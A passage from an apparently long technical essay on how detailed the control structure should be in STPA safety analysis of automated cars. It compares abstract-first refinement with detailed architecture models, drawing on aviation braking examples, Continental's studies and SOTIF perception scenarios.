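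### Unsafe without a fault

The handover works less well for the SOTIF version of the tunnel crash, in which the exposure controller meets its specification but reacts too slowly. Every branch of the tree ends in a failure, but nothing fails in this crash. The supplier's FMEA has the same gap if its engineers ask only how the controller could depart from its design. Engineers can add "exposure adapts too slowly" to either analysis if they already know about the problem, but they are unlikely to discover it by looking for failures. They also can't give it an ordinary failure rate, because the risk depends on how often the car comes out of a tunnel into bright sun with something standing in its lane.

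Timing is another difficulty. Kölln describes fault trees as linear chains of events and notes that carmakers don't normally use the extensions that account for the order of events. Whether the car brakes in time depends on how quickly the loop between the exposure controller and the image sensor settles, and this settling time is hard to express as a combination of failures.

The Uber crash also involved a problem inside the perception system, where the software kept changing its classification of the woman even though no component had failed. The crash therefore supports including the developers and the driver in the control structure, but it gives little support for leaving perception to failure-based methods.

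Supporters of the vehicle-level view can answer that SOTIF methods should cover perception. VDA recommends SOTIF analysis for perception algorithms, which may behave unsafely because of insufficient training data, a misinterpreted sensor signal or an unanticipated condition. In this analysis, engineers define what the function should do, look for situations in which it could be unsafe while working correctly, and assess the risk. They then choose countermeasures, test them and repeat the process as they learn more.

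Engineers would include tunnel exits among the situations to examine for the camera module. They could film exits at different speeds and light levels and measure how long the lorry stays missing from the object list. If it is missing for too long, they could require faster exposure control, give the radar more weight after a tunnel, or keep the function from operating there. They could do all of this without a control structure of the camera.

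This answer is convincing for tunnel exits, because camera engineers know that sudden changes in light cause trouble, but less so for situations that nobody has thought of. VDA acknowledges that finding unsafe scenarios is difficult, especially with machine learning, and that unrecognised conditions can limit the value of the analysis. It adds that engineers need other procedures, such as FMEA, to derive specific countermeasures.

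ISO 21448 itself includes an STPA example, so SOTIF analysis is not a clear alternative to STPA either. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (Graubohm, Loba and colleagues, 2023) uses STPA to identify the conditions that trigger SOTIF hazards. If a team hands the camera module to SOTIF specialists, the specialists may therefore use STPA too, and will then have to decide how much of the camera to draw.

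## The case for starting abstract and adding detail in steps

In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas advise engineers to start with a few abstract boxes, work through the steps of STPA, then add detail inside the boxes and repeat the steps. On this view there is no single right abstraction level, and engineers can analyse the whole car first and the camera module in a later pass.

The main reason to start abstract and add detail in steps is that safety depends on how components interact. A team that looks at the behaviour of the whole system first can pick out the dangerous interactions at the start. If it began with the components, it would have to collect all their interactions and then work out which ones are dangerous.

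The other reason to start abstract is that an abstract drawing requires hardly any design decisions, so a team can analyse it before the architecture exists and use the results to shape the architecture. Leveson and Thomas cite a 1984 estimate by Frola and Miller that engineers make 70–90% of safety-related design decisions during concept development. The figure is old and comes from a report on aircraft procurement, so it is a weak guide to how carmakers work today. In more recent research on the idea, Justin Poh's 2025 dissertation proposes a process for turning STPA results into the control behaviour a system needs, then exploring architectures that could provide it. Poh applied the process to air traffic management for aircraft flying over cities.

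Teams working on automated vehicles often start too late for this because they build on existing software. Leveson and Thomas still recommend a coarse first pass, since it gives quicker results and reveals broad problems before the team works on the details.

### Keeping the hazards abstract

In the handbook, a hazard has three parts: the system (here the car), an unsafe condition (not keeping a safe distance), and a link to the losses it can cause.

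Leveson and Thomas leave components out of hazard statements because naming one makes other causes easy to overlook. A team that lists "brake failure" as a hazard will look for reasons the brakes could fail, and may never ask why working brakes received no command. The battery-level hazard in Mallya and colleagues' study also names a component, the battery management system, so it would count as a cause rather than a hazard when the system under analysis is the car.

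The condition must also be one that designers want to prevent altogether. A car at 110 km/h can kill someone, but a motorway function has to drive at about that speed, so the speed alone is not a hazard. The description of a hazard should not use the word "unsafe", because "the car is in an unsafe state" does not specify which states are unsafe.

The limit of about seven to ten hazards is a rule of thumb meant to keep the list short enough for reviewers to notice missing hazards.

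Teams that need more detail can split a hazard into sub-hazards by asking what they would have to control to prevent it. Leveson and Thomas use the example of an aircraft that comes too close to other objects on the ground. Preventing this requires controlling the aircraft's deceleration, acceleration and steering, and Leveson and Thomas derive ten sub-hazards from these three. One is insufficient deceleration after landing, which leads to a more precise constraint that the aircraft must slow down at a certain rate within a certain number of seconds. The numbers are left open until the design is further along.

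Sub-hazards still don't refer to specific components. Insufficient deceleration of the highway vehicle could come from the brakes, the planner or the driver, and the team doesn't have to decide which yet. Defining sub-hazards is optional, and Leveson and Thomas suggest that beginners practise on systems that don't need them.

### What to leave out of the first drawing

The handbook keeps its first diagrams simple by grouping two or three pilots into one flight crew and the many onboard computers into "aircraft automation". Analysts can group commands in the same way. They might begin with a climb manoeuvre and later split it into pitch and thrust commands, without listing each button and lever in the cockpit.

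Analysts also leave out most of what lies between a controller and the process it controls. A remote pilot's command to a drone may pass through a button, an encoder, a network switch, a radio transmitter and a satellite, but the first drawing needs only one arrow from the pilot to the drone. The team can add actuators and sensors when it writes loss scenarios. According to Leveson and Thomas, step three can start once the drawing has at least one controller, one control action and one controlled process.

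The vehicle-level drawing of the highway vehicle would therefore be enough to start with. It shows only three commands from the ADS: accelerate, brake and steer. If the carmaker adds a remote support centre, it becomes another box, and the mobile network connecting it to the car is left out for now.

This advice applies to detail that is unknown or distracting. When the team already knows who controls what, Leveson and Thomas see no reason to deliberately omit high-level information. For example, if the driver can override the ADS, that command belongs in the first drawing.

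### Opening up an aircraft's brakes

The handbook's longest example of refinement starts from the constraint that an aircraft must slow down in time after landing or a rejected take-off. The analysts first name subsystems that could enforce it, such as wheel brakes and reverse thrust. They then choose the wheel brakes and ask who will control them. The crew could do it alone, but the analysts add a brake control unit that can also brake automatically.

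Next, the analyst assigns responsibilities to each controller. The control unit has to pulse the brakes in a skid and engage them automatically on landing. The crew has to decide when braking is needed, monitor the control unit, and switch it off if it malfunctions. The commands follow from these responsibilities, so the crew needs one for braking manually and another for disarming the unit.

The analysts derive the feedback from the information each controller needs. For example, the control unit needs the wheel speeds to detect a skid and pulse the brakes. Finally, they divide the control unit into two controllers, one for automatic braking and one for the hydraulics.

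This procedure gives the team a reason for every box and arrow. Engineers who instead copy an architecture diagram get all the boxes at once, with no indication of which ones matter for a given hazard. The procedure can also expose flaws before the team analyzes any unsafe control actions, such as a controller that lacks the feedback it needs to carry out one of its responsibilities.

A later chapter returns to the same brakes and shows what each level adds. It begins with the pilot, the automation and the physical aircraft, then moves to three ways of slowing down on the ground: reverse thrusters, wheel brakes and spoilers, which are panels on the wings. At this level, Leveson and Thomas find constraints on how the three work together. For instance, the automatic brakes must not engage while the engines are pushing the aircraft forward, and the spoilers must deploy when the wheel brakes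 come on above a certain speed. A team that began with the wheel brakes would have no spoilers in its drawing and could easily miss the second constraint.

Two levels further down, the drawing includes three valves that the hydraulic controller operates. Analysts can now add a constraint that they could not have written without the valves in the drawing: the controller must not open a particular shutoff valve when a fault requires the backup brakes, because the aircraft would lose both its normal and its backup braking.

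The example is clear, but the method's developers built it for teaching, around a technology that engineers know well. It shows that a team can follow the procedure from the aircraft down to a valve. A teaching example can't show whether that team would find more than a team that started with the valves.

### Refinement on real cars

Thomas (2020), in *Introduction to STPA*, presents a Lincoln MKZ that runs the open-source driving software Apollo 2.0, a case closer to the highway vehicle. The first of three drawings shows the self-driving car as one box, surrounded by the safety drivers and the organisation that tests the car, including programme managers, route planners, trainers and the people who review each drive. One of the commands is the decision whether to go ahead with a test.

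The second drawing splits the safety drivers into a pilot and a copilot, and the car into a driver interface, the Apollo software, the sensors and the vehicle itself, with an emergency stop. The third drawing shows the Apollo software's modules for routing, localisation, perception, prediction, planning and control.

Thomas adds detail to one part of the system at a time and leaves out much of the rest. The second drawing omits the programme managers and trainers, and the third, which shows the inside of Apollo, omits the pilots. This keeps the drawings readable, but the team has to keep all three. An analyst who had only the third could not see that a badly trained safety driver might fail to take over when the planning module makes a mistake.

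*STPA: A Systems Approach Applicable to Self-Driving Cars*, an MIT conference paper on what seems to be the same case, derives safety requirements at all these levels, from programme management and safety driver training to interactions between software functions. The car's software already existed, so the case also shows that a team can start at an abstract level even when it has a detailed architecture.

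Cabosky (2020), in *Application of hierarchy to STPA*, examined more directly what each level of abstraction contributes. Analysts already knew they could use STPA with more or less detail, but nobody had documented what types of recommendation they could make as they added detail. Cabosky analyzed a highway traffic assistant proposed by Zenuity, a developer of driver-assistance software. The assistant was an SAE Level 2 feature, meaning that the car steers and controls its speed but the driver has to watch the road throughout.

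Cabosky analysed the feature at three levels of detail, starting with basic scenarios and refining them along with the control structure and the unsafe control actions. The analysis concentrated on the interface between the driver and the feature, and used an extension of STPA for human factors. Cabosky concluded that each level gave significant insights into the design, so a team can make useful recommendations early and refine them later.

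This thesis is the most relevant evidence for the approach because it concerns a car and studies the level of detail directly. It supports the claim that the coarse pass is worth doing for its own results. But it is one analyst's work on one feature, and Thomas supervised it, so it is not an independent test of the handbook's advice.

The focus on the driver may also have favoured the coarse level. Miscommunication between a driver and a feature can take many forms, and analysts can study most of them with the feature drawn as one box. The first pass would probably find less if analysts were studying how a camera stops detecting a lorry.

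When one person carries out an analysis from coarse to fine, they bring what they learned at the first level into the second, so you can't tell from the results whether the first level was necessary. Finding out would take a second analyst of similar skill who starts with the most detailed drawing.

### One braking command at three levels

The hypothetical highway vehicle can illustrate how a team keeps the links between levels. Suppose the motorway is icy and a lorry is standing in the lane. This time the ADS detects the lorry and starts to brake, but stops braking while the car is still moving. The hazard is again H1, in which the car does not keep a safe distance from objects ahead.

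| Label | Abstraction level | Unsafe control action | Leads to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V1 | Vehicle | The ADS stops providing the brake command too soon when the car is approaching a stationary vehicle | H1 |
| S1 | System | The planner provides a constant-speed trajectory when a stationary vehicle is still in the lane | V1 |
| S2 | System | The motion controller stops providing the brake request too soon when the trajectory calls for a stop | V1 |
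| B1 | Subsystem | The pressure controller in the brake system reduces the brake pressure too late when the wheels have locked | S2 |

At vehicle level, the team asks why the ADS would stop braking. It could wrongly register that the lane is clear or that the car has already stopped. To find out how either error could happen, the team models the components inside the ADS. The single brake command becomes two commands, the planner's trajectory and the motion controller's brake request, and V1 splits into S1 and S2. Wrong information about the lane leads to S1, and wrong information about the car's speed leads to S2.

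The team follows S2 further. The motion controller gets the car's speed from wheel sensors. On ice, the wheels can lock while the car slides on, and the sensors then report a speed of zero. The motion controller registers a standstill, ends the brake request, and switches to a weaker brake meant for holding a parked car. Leveson and Thomas describe a similar scenario for the aircraft, in which the wheel speed momentarily reads zero during anti-skid braking and the control unit's process model shows that the aircraft has stopped.

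The team next adds detail to the brake system, which contains a pressure controller. This controller should ease the brakes when a wheel locks, so that the wheel can turn again. In B1, it does this too late, and the false reading lasts long enough for the motion controller to act on it.

S2 is linked to V1 because the motion controller's request is one part of the ADS's brake command, but B1 leads to S2 only by distorting the feedback, since the pressure controller is below the motion controller and gives it no commands. If the team records only the labels, an engineer who reads the table a year later will struggle to see the connection. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to write down their reasoning whenever the link between an unsafe control action and a hazard isn't obvious, and the same advice makes sense here.

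Each level leads to its own requirement:

- The ADS must keep braking until the car has stopped or the lane ahead is clear (V1).
- The motion controller must confirm a standstill with a second source, such as an acceleration sensor, before it ends the brake request (S2).
- The pressure controller must reduce the pressure within a set number of milliseconds after the wheels lock (B1).

If someone later proposes a slower and cheaper pressure controller, the engineers can trace the time limit back through S2 and V1 to the hazard. They may find that the second speed source already prevents the false standstill, so this scenario no longer justifies the limit. They would still have to check the other scenarios, since locked wheels also make a car hard to steer.

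### What happens to the coarse drawing

Refinement has a practical weakness. When the team splits the ADS box into a planner and a motion controller, these replace it in the diagram. If the team keeps refining this way, it could end up with one large, flat diagram of small parts and no usable record of the earlier levels. Rejzek, Björnsdóttir and Krauss (2017), in *Modelling Multiple Levels of Abstraction in Hierarchical Control Structures*, observe that analysts typically discard their abstract diagrams as the analysis progresses.

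This would matter to the carmaker if it changed its brake supplier. The new brake system might have no pressure controller of the same kind, and B1 would no longer apply. With the system-level drawing, the team could keep V1, S1 and S2 and replace only the analysis of what is inside the brake system. With only the flat diagram, the team would first have to work out which parts of the analysis the change affects.

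Leveson and Thomas partly address this in the handbook by keeping the links between findings at all levels. The links form a tree, so V1 would be kept even if the vehicle-level drawing were not. But without that drawing, a team can't easily check an old finding, and it can't go back and look for a vehicle-level command that the first pass missed.

Rejzek and colleagues propose separating the model from its views. The model is the full record of controllers, commands, feedback and controlled processes. A view is one diagram, table or description that presents part of it. Analysts must then be able to put the same element on more than one diagram and record that one element is the parent of another. In the highway vehicle, the ADS would be the parent of the planner and the motion controller, and all three would stay in the model.

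The difficulty is keeping the views consistent. Rejzek and colleagues worked through several uses of multiple diagrams, derived rules for each, and checked them against examples afterwards. They began with diagrams that show different sides of a system at the same level of detail, such as its development and its operation, and found 12 rules. Four of them are:

- The same controller may appear on several diagrams.
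- A diagram may show only some of the commands that a controller gives or receives.
- Every element must appear on at least one diagram.
- Analysts must look for unsafe control actions in all commands, whichever diagram they are on.

They found 22 rules and consistency considerations for levels of abstraction, and spell out two that concern feedback. A feedback signal may have more than one receiver, but those receivers must be parent and child. For example, the car's speed goes to the ADS in the vehicle-level view and to the motion controller in the system-level view. This is allowed because the motion controller is part of the ADS.

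If the speed also goes to a display for the driver, the rule requires the team to enter a second feedback signal, because the driver is not part of the ADS. Taken literally, the rule also requires separate entries for the planner and the motion controller, since neither is the parent of the other. Separate entries are useful in step four, because one signal could arrive late while the other arrives on time, and the planner and the motion controller would then work with different speeds.

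The rule about examining every command adds work. Rejzek and colleagues treat the first set of rules as a prerequisite for their other uses of multiple diagrams, so it presumably applies to levels of abstraction too. A team that keeps the vehicle-level view then has to maintain the unsafe control actions for the brake command as well as those for the trajectory and the brake request.

Rejzek and colleagues name two drawbacks of their approach. Analysts may concentrate on separate diagrams and lose sight of the whole, and they need software to keep the diagrams consistent. The examples come mostly from medicine, and the next step was to try the approach on parts of a particle accelerator facility in Sweden. The approach is a sensible way to avoid losing the coarse diagram, but it only addresses record-keeping. Its rules don't tell a team which levels to draw.

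*System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Layers of System Safety* (Hegde, Yako and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this gap. It applies STPA at several levels to a ride-sharing service with automated vehicles. One unsafe control action at the service level is that the operations centre assigns a trip with a hazardous pick-up location. The paper defines an analysis level as a group of system elements whose interactions analysts examine within a common boundary, so each level has its own boundary as well as its own amount of detail. It also presents two different hierarchies for the same service.

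Hegde and colleagues also suggest, as future work, separating abstraction from "structural aggregation", which seems to mean grouping parts into a larger whole. The handbook's examples include both. "Flight crew" is a group of pilots, so refining it shows the individual pilots already in the group. "Climb" is an abstract command that engineers could implement with different combinations of pitch and thrust. When a team refines a command like this, it may be making a design decision, and should examine the alternatives before drawing one.

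### When to stop

A team can nearly always add another level of detail. The pressure controller contains software, the software contains functions, and some of those functions control others. A rule for when to stop adding detail is therefore at least as necessary as a rule for where to start.

Leveson and Thomas come closest to one when they write that refinement continues until the hazards have been "adequately analyzed and handled in the design". This is a reasonable goal, but two competent teams could disagree about whether they have reached it. Elsewhere they write that the process continues throughout development. That ties the depth of the analysis to the design work, since there is something new to analyse while engineers are still making decisions. This guidance is less helpful for the camera module, which another company may have finished designing before the carmaker buys it.

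The limit of seven to ten applies only to hazards, and the handbook's guidance on control structures includes no similar number for boxes or levels. Hegde and colleagues tell teams to identify the level of detail they need or want when they plan the analysis, along with its goals and areas of concern, but give no criterion for choosing that level. Kölln advises being as coarse as possible and as specific as necessary, but doesn't define "necessary".

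A more usable rule follows from the purpose of loss scenarios, which is to establish what the design must do. The team could leave a box closed once requirements on it address every scenario involving it, provided its developers can meet those requirements and someone can test them from the outside. For the brake system, one such requirement might be to report the car's true speed even when all the wheels have locked. If the supplier can demonstrate this, the carmaker doesn't need to draw the pressure controller. If the supplier says its sensors can't do it, the team has to open the box or change the design around it.

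Under this rule, some parts of the diagram would have more detail than others. The team might add detail to the brake system, where a speed signal has turned out to be misleading, and leave the steering as it is. The handbook's aircraft example also varies in detail, showing the wheel brakes down to their valves but the reverse thrusters as a single box.

The rule has a serious flaw, though, because it covers only the scenarios the team has already found. If nobody has thought of tunnel exits, the list of scenarios for the closed camera module will look complete, and the team will stop too early.

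The team can reduce this risk by analyzing a few boxes in more detail than seems necessary and recording what it learns, much as Cabosky did for three levels of one feature. If the extra level yields only more detailed versions of existing requirements, the team has some grounds for not breaking down similar boxes. If it yields an unexpected requirement, the team stopped too soon and should break down the others too.

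## The case for one detailed model of the whole architecture

A team that adds detail in steps has to decide which components to break down further, and it may not break down the camera module because nobody has thought about how the camera behaves at tunnel exits. Some analysts avoid this decision by including the main modules of the ADS and the rest of the car in one model from the start.

Supporters of a single detailed model mainly argue that many SOTIF problems arise inside perception and planning. ISO 21448 gives the example of an emergency braking system that misclassifies a traffic sign and brakes for it. Graubohm and colleagues point out that the trigger is on the road, but the weakness is in whichever component classifies objects. Ahlbrecht and colleagues describe a similar case at a bus stop, where a vehicle drives over a kerb hidden by snow and gets too close to a person waiting.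 They treat both the snow and the vehicle's inability to handle covered kerbs as causal factors, the STPA term for circumstances that contribute to a loss scenario. A model that includes perception, localisation and fusion gives analysts a list of places to look for such weaknesses.

Ahlbrecht and colleagues also report that other researchers argue control structures need more detail before STPA can cover causes related to perception. Becker and colleagues managed with a coarser control structure, but they had a detailed block diagram to work from.

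Studies mentioned in discussions of this approach differ in how much of the ADS's internal structure they show. Some have a detailed architecture diagram but a rather coarse control structure.

### A fully automated vehicle at Continental

The best-known example comes from the University of Stuttgart and Continental, a large German car parts supplier. Abdulkhaleq and colleagues analysed an SAE Level 5 vehicle that Continental was developing. *A systematic approach based on STPA for developing a dependable architecture* (Lammering and Abdulkhaleq, 2016) shows the modules in each of the three groups (sense, plan and act).

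Sensor data goes into an environment model and a vehicle model. The environment model contains the road, moving objects and a map, while the vehicle model contains the car's own position and motion. A driving strategy module chooses manoeuvres for the trajectory planner, which plans a path and checks it for collisions. Motion control has one controller for steering and another for speed.

The analysis produced 24 accidents (roughly what the handbook calls losses), 176 hazards, 27 unsafe control actions and 129 unsafe scenarios. The 2016 talk gives 26 accidents, 29 hazardous control actions and 229 scenarios, but the same number of hazards. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO26262 for developing a Safe Architecture* (Abdulkhaleq and Lammering, 2017) again reports 176 hazards in nine categories. The publications therefore seem to describe one analysis at different stages and shouldn't count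 as independent studies.

The analysts took the hazards from STPA, rated them in the HARA of ISO 26262, and used the driving situations from the HARA to fill in the STPA process model. One variable in the process model was road type, with values such as highway, intersection and city. XSTAMPP, a software tool for STPA, then combined the variables into a table of contexts in which a command could be dangerous.

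This made the requirements more specific. The first version required the driving platform to always provide a trajectory. The refined version added that motion control needs the trajectory to adjust the throttle and brakes when the car is moving and there is traffic ahead. The extra detail came from the driving situation, so the analysts didn't have to look inside any more modules.

In one of the 27 unsafe control actions, the driving platform gives motion control no valid trajectory when the car is going too fast on a highway. A trajectory in this design is a series of points, each with a time, position, speed, acceleration, direction and several other values, and "valid" covers all of them. Abdulkhaleq and Lammering's "Level 0" drawing treats the whole platform as the controller. If the control structure included the planner's modules, the team could ask separately whether the driving strategy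 chose a bad manoeuvre or the trajectory planner calculated a bad path.

### The level of the 176 hazards

The hazard list is much more detailed than the commands. Lammering and Abdulkhaleq sort it as follows:

| Category | Number of hazards |
| --- | --- |
| Control | 47 |
| Environment model | 34 |
| Decision making | 30 |
| Object detection | 23 |
| Security | 15 |
| Data communication | 10 |
| Localisation and mapping | 8 |
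| Defects in individual control units | 5 |
| Road surface detection | 4 |

Five of these categories (environment model, decision making, object detection, localisation and road surface detection) concern perception or planning, and they contain 99 hazards, or 56% of the total. Most of the list therefore seems to describe errors inside the ADS. Control hazards, such as a loss of steering or braking, are closer to the handbook's sense of a hazard. But one example, in which the vehicle loses steering control because it has received a wrong torque value, combines a hazard with its cause.

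The accidents have the same problem. One is a collision after the car loses contact with the backend servers, and another is a collision caused by a wrong driving strategy. Leveson and Thomas would group both under a single loss, death or injury.

This explains how the list could grow so far beyond the handbook's seven to ten hazards. It also explains why Continental's team started with 176 hazards and found only 27 unsafe control actions, while Kölln started with 13 hazards and found 252 for one vehicle. The Continental team put the detail into step one, where STPA gives the least help. Graubohm and colleagues stress that STPA requires analysts to write down the hazards at the start but contributes little to finding them. Lammering and Abdulkhaleq themselves mention the completeness of the hazard list as an issue.

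A reviewer can check a short list of vehicle-level hazards by asking how a car can hurt someone. A list of internal errors has no comparable check, because the number of errors grows with the number of modules in the architecture.

Module-level hazards are also hard to rate. Abdulkhaleq and colleagues rated the loss of steering control ASIL C, based on the highest severity, medium exposure for highway driving, and the worst controllability, since a Level 5 car has no driver to step in. Mallya and colleagues assumed that highway driving takes up more than 10% of operating time, which is the next exposure class up and would make the same hazard ASIL D.

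Lost steering on a highway at least has a clear severity. Wrong data from the environment model, another hazard on the list, has no severity of its own, and neither does the motion controller's unwanted brake request.

The list is still useful in step four as a catalogue of causes, for example when a team asks why the planner's model of the road was wrong.

### Changing lanes with the Cruising Chauffeur

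In *Missing no Interaction*, Abdulkhaleq, Baumeister and colleagues (2018) applied STPA to another Continental project, the Cruising Chauffeur. This SAE Level 4 system drives on motorways, including in traffic jams, and may drive for a long time before the driver takes over again. To limit the effort, they analysed only its lane changes.

They looked for hazards that arise without a malfunction, from the system's interactions with its driver, other road users and the surroundings. They called this "safety in use", and it overlaps heavily with SOTIF. The analysis produced 12 hazards, 14 unsafe control actions and 41 requirements.

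A safety expert at Continental had already produced requirements by brainstorming, and six of them concerned lane changes. Three of the six matched an STPA requirement. STPA missed the requirements that the car must not change lanes while handing control to the driver and that it must watch for motorcycles riding between lanes.

The brainstorming had gaps too. One STPA requirement was that lane markings be visible and in good condition, which a car's designers can't ensure. But discussing it led to a new requirement they can meet: the car must not change lanes when it can't detect the marking it would cross, because the line might be solid.

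Six requirements are too few for a reliable comparison, and another expert might have thought of different ones. The comparison is more informative about how the two methods word their requirements. Two of the three matches were:

| Brainstorming | STPA |
| --- | --- |
| Do not block the corridor that traffic has formed for emergency vehicles | Do not request a lane change when traffic or road conditions do not allow it |
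| Change lanes only if the new lane is long enough to brake to a standstill | Abort a lane change if its preconditions change unexpectedly |

The STPA requirements cover the brainstormed ones, but a developer who reads only the right-hand column is unlikely to think of an ambulance. Abdulkhaleq and colleagues found that many of the STPA requirements for safety in use were abstract in this way. They warn that developers may not recognise the danger and may build something that doesn't work in the special case. For example, a developer could program the car to check for a gap in traffic before it moves over, and the car could then mistake an emergency corridor for an ordinary gap.

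This result is surprising for a project with a detailed, layered architecture. The search for causal factors, the most detailed part of the analysis, did little to supply the missing specifics. The great majority of the requirements from that step concerned malfunctioning components, so they belonged to functional safety.

A more likely explanation is that the analysis covered only two traffic situations, while the expert had usually pictured a different situation for each requirement. Because emergency corridors form on the road, analysts could model every module of the planner without coming across one. Abdulkhaleq and colleagues suggest identifying more traffic situations, either at the start of the STPA or during the causal analysis.

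The study isn't a clean test of detailed control structures, though. In its published examples, the Cruising Chauffeur as a whole sends the lane change request to motion control, much as the driving platform sends the trajectory in the Level 5 study. A diagram with separate modules might have led to more specific requirements, such as how the planner uses lane markings, but it would not have supplied the ambulance example.

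### One hazard and 103 loss scenarios

Graubohm and colleagues, at the Technical University of Braunschweig, come closer to analysing what happens inside the modules. Their example is an SAE Level 4 vehicle that a remote operator can also control. They divide the control structure strictly into processes, sensors, controllers and actuators, and contrast this with the very abstract control structure in ISO 21448's STPA example.

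Dividing the ADS into sensors, controllers and actuators is useful because it prompts analysts to ask different questions about each. They can ask what might keep a sensor from detecting something, how a controller's process model might be wrong, and whether an actuator can carry out its commands. If the model shows the entire ADS as one box, analysts have to think of these questions without that prompt.

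The analysis starts from a single hazard, that the vehicle does not keep an adequate distance from pedestrians. It then proceeds in five stages:

- The analysts describe two ways the vehicle could behave dangerously. It could fail to stop for a pedestrian in its lane, or it could leave its lane towards a pedestrian nearby.
- They look at the trajectory, the control commands to the vehicle and the remote operator's commands, and find 14 unsafe control actions. They set aside two that involve human error in remote operation.
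- From the other 12, they derive 103 loss scenarios. In one, the motion controller gives no brake command because the car estimates its own motion poorly.
- They remove 48 scenarios, mainly faults in control units and communication networks, because these belong to functional safety.
- They connect the remaining 55 scenarios to 18 triggering conditions, and describe the functional insufficiency that links each pair.

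For example, a low sun can blind the sensors. If the perception system isn't robust enough against glare, it passes on wrong information, and the car reacts too late to a person in its path.

This study keeps the hazard at vehicle level and puts the detail into the scenarios, which avoids the main weakness of Continental's list. Analysts can evidently show the modules without naming them in the hazards.

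Graubohm and colleagues also criticise how the ISO example deals with causes. It lists causal factors without writing full loss scenarios, and it doesn't separate triggering conditions, such as glare, from insufficiencies, such as a sensor that performs poorly in glare. They think this could considerably limit what analysts find, because it covers only weaknesses the analysts already know about.

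According to Graubohm and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues argued in 2022 that STPA gives too little guidance on drawing the control structure and so leads to random brainstorming. Graubohm and colleagues agree that guidance is lacking, but they find the search for causes systematic and less dependent on one person's experience.

That may be right, but the study can't confirm it. The published triggering conditions include rain, a wet road, a dirty vehicle and a low sun, all of which an experienced engineer would probably name without STPA. Graubohm and colleagues limited themselves to 18 conditions that cover the main dimensions because they wanted to test the procedure, not to compile a complete list. It is still unknown whether a detailed model helps a team discover unfamiliar conditions.

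A detailed model also can't make up for a kind of dangerous behaviour that analysts missed earlier in the analysis, because they won't look for the commands that cause it. For example, the two behaviours in this study don't cover a car that has stopped at a crossing and moves off while someone is still in front of it.

STPA distinguishes between a flawed control algorithm and a flawed process model, but the possible causes were the same for the vehicle's control units, so Graubohm and colleagues suggest that dropping the distinction could save effort. They also note that more detailed scenarios could help analysts find triggering conditions but would make it harder for them to do the analysis efficiently.

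The paper leaves open whether the approach scales. If each of Kölln's 13 hazards produced as many scenarios as this one, a team would have to work through more than 1,300 scenarios.

### Every expert and every change

Nouri and colleagues object to models that show all modules as white boxes. Building such models requires experts from every field involved, and carmakers and suppliers must share designs they normally keep from each other. One expert interviewed for the study thought full transparency might be possible only in open-source projects.

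They also object to the maintenance work, because whenever someone changes a component, every company involved has to check whether the change affects its own parts. This matters more for software that developers update every few weeks than for a mechanical brake.

In the Braunschweig study, some triggering conditions are connected to more than 40 of the 55 scenarios. If a new camera handles one of those conditions differently, the team has to reconsider most of its SOTIF analysis.

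Good records can reduce the work. Graubohm and colleagues store each scenario with exactly one unsafe control action and all its triggering conditions, so a team can look up which scenarios a change affects. They had to build their own tables because neither XSTAMPP nor STAMP Workbench, another STPA tool, could document the analysis properly.

Nouri and colleagues use the Continental work as their example of a white-box model and write that it covers "the most granular level". Judging by the 2016 talk, this is inaccurate. Lammering and Abdulkhaleq describe three levels: the vehicle, systems such as the driving strategy and the trajectory planner, and the software and hardware components. They report results only for the vehicle level and leave the other two for future work. They also say that linking control structures across levels is an issue and that XSTAMPP didn't support it.

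The 2017 paper also leaves the software level for later. The description by Nouri and colleagues fits the architecture diagram and hazard list but not the control structure. Their objections to white-box models may still be correct, but Continental's analysis provides little evidence for them.

### A pedestrian detector and the brakes

The same critics have a better example in the 2022 study by Celik and colleagues, who used STPA to derive safety requirements for a machine-learning component that detects pedestrians. The study was part of KI Absicherung, a German project on safe AI for automated driving. (Abdulkhaleq was a co-author here too, so much of the work in this area comes from overlapping teams.)

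The detector is part of a pedestrian collision avoidance system, and the control structure covers the whole function, including the actuators and the driver interface. Nouri and colleagues consider these parts irrelevant to the detector and say they can distract the analysts, even if all the necessary experts are present.

However, an engineer who writes the detector's requirements needs to know how the actuators behave. Suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h, or about 14 metres per second, and a new brake system takes 0.3 seconds longer to respond. The car then travels about 4 metres further before it starts to slow down, so the detector has to recognise a pedestrian 4 metres earlier.

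Including the driver interface is harder to justify. If the system warns the driver first and brakes only if the driver doesn't react, the detector has to allow time for the warning. If the car brakes by itself, the analysts could probably leave the interface out.

A carmaker could also give the detector's developers the braking time as a single number. They would then not need a drawing of the brakes, as long as someone updates the number when the brakes change. The actuators are therefore a reason to analyse the whole function, but not necessarily to show every module in detail.

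### A path that crosses modules

Supporters of a whole model can reply that some dangerous paths run through several modules, so analysts can't follow them in a diagram of only one. A likely example comes from the Cruising Chauffeur study, where one STPA requirement is that the car must not lose track of other road users while it changes lanes. Abdulkhaleq and colleagues point out that this could happen even without a malfunction, if the car's sideways or turning movement disturbs the sensors.

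Suppose the highway vehicle starts to change lanes while a motorcycle is approaching in the next lane, and only a rear-facing camera can see it:

1. The planner provides a trajectory into the next lane.
2. The motion controller steers, and the car begins to turn.
3. The turn shifts the camera's view, and the tracker loses the motorcycle for half a second.
4. The fusion module removes the motorcycle from the environment model.
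5. The planner's process model shows a clear lane, so the planner continues the lane change.

Every module may have met its specification. The camera supplier may have agreed with the carmaker that the tracker can lose an object for half a second, and the planner may be allowed to continue as long as the lane appears clear. The danger arises because the planner's own command removes the information that would have made it stop.

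With all five modules in one drawing, an analyst can trace this loop from the planner and back to it. The supplier's engineers may know that the tracker loses objects when the camera turns, but their drawing doesn't include the planner, so they may not realise that this happens just when the car most needs to see the next lane.

In the published study, though, a coarse drawing and people who understood the sensors were enough to raise the issue. The requirement came from an analysis that treated the Cruising Chauffeur as one controller, and the explanation about the sensors came up when the team compared that requirement with the brainstormed ones.

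## The case for dividing control by kind of driving decision

In most detailed models, the boxes represent hardware and software components, such as sensors, fusion and planner. Analysts can also divide the ADS by the kind of decision it makes, regardless of which computer makes it or who built that computer. Yang and colleagues, from the Chinese carmaker FAW and the consultancy Omnex, proposed this in 2023 for an SAE Level 3 highway pilot, a function much like the highway vehicle's.

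The division comes from SAE J3016, which defines the SAE Levels. It separates strategic decisions about the destination and route, tactical decisions about manoeuvres, and operational control of steering and speed. These categories are more stable than a vehicle's architecture. A carmaker that replaces its camera or moves two functions onto one computer still needs a controller that decides when to change lanes, so the team can keep the same boxes in its control structure diagram.

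### Three controllers in a highway pilot

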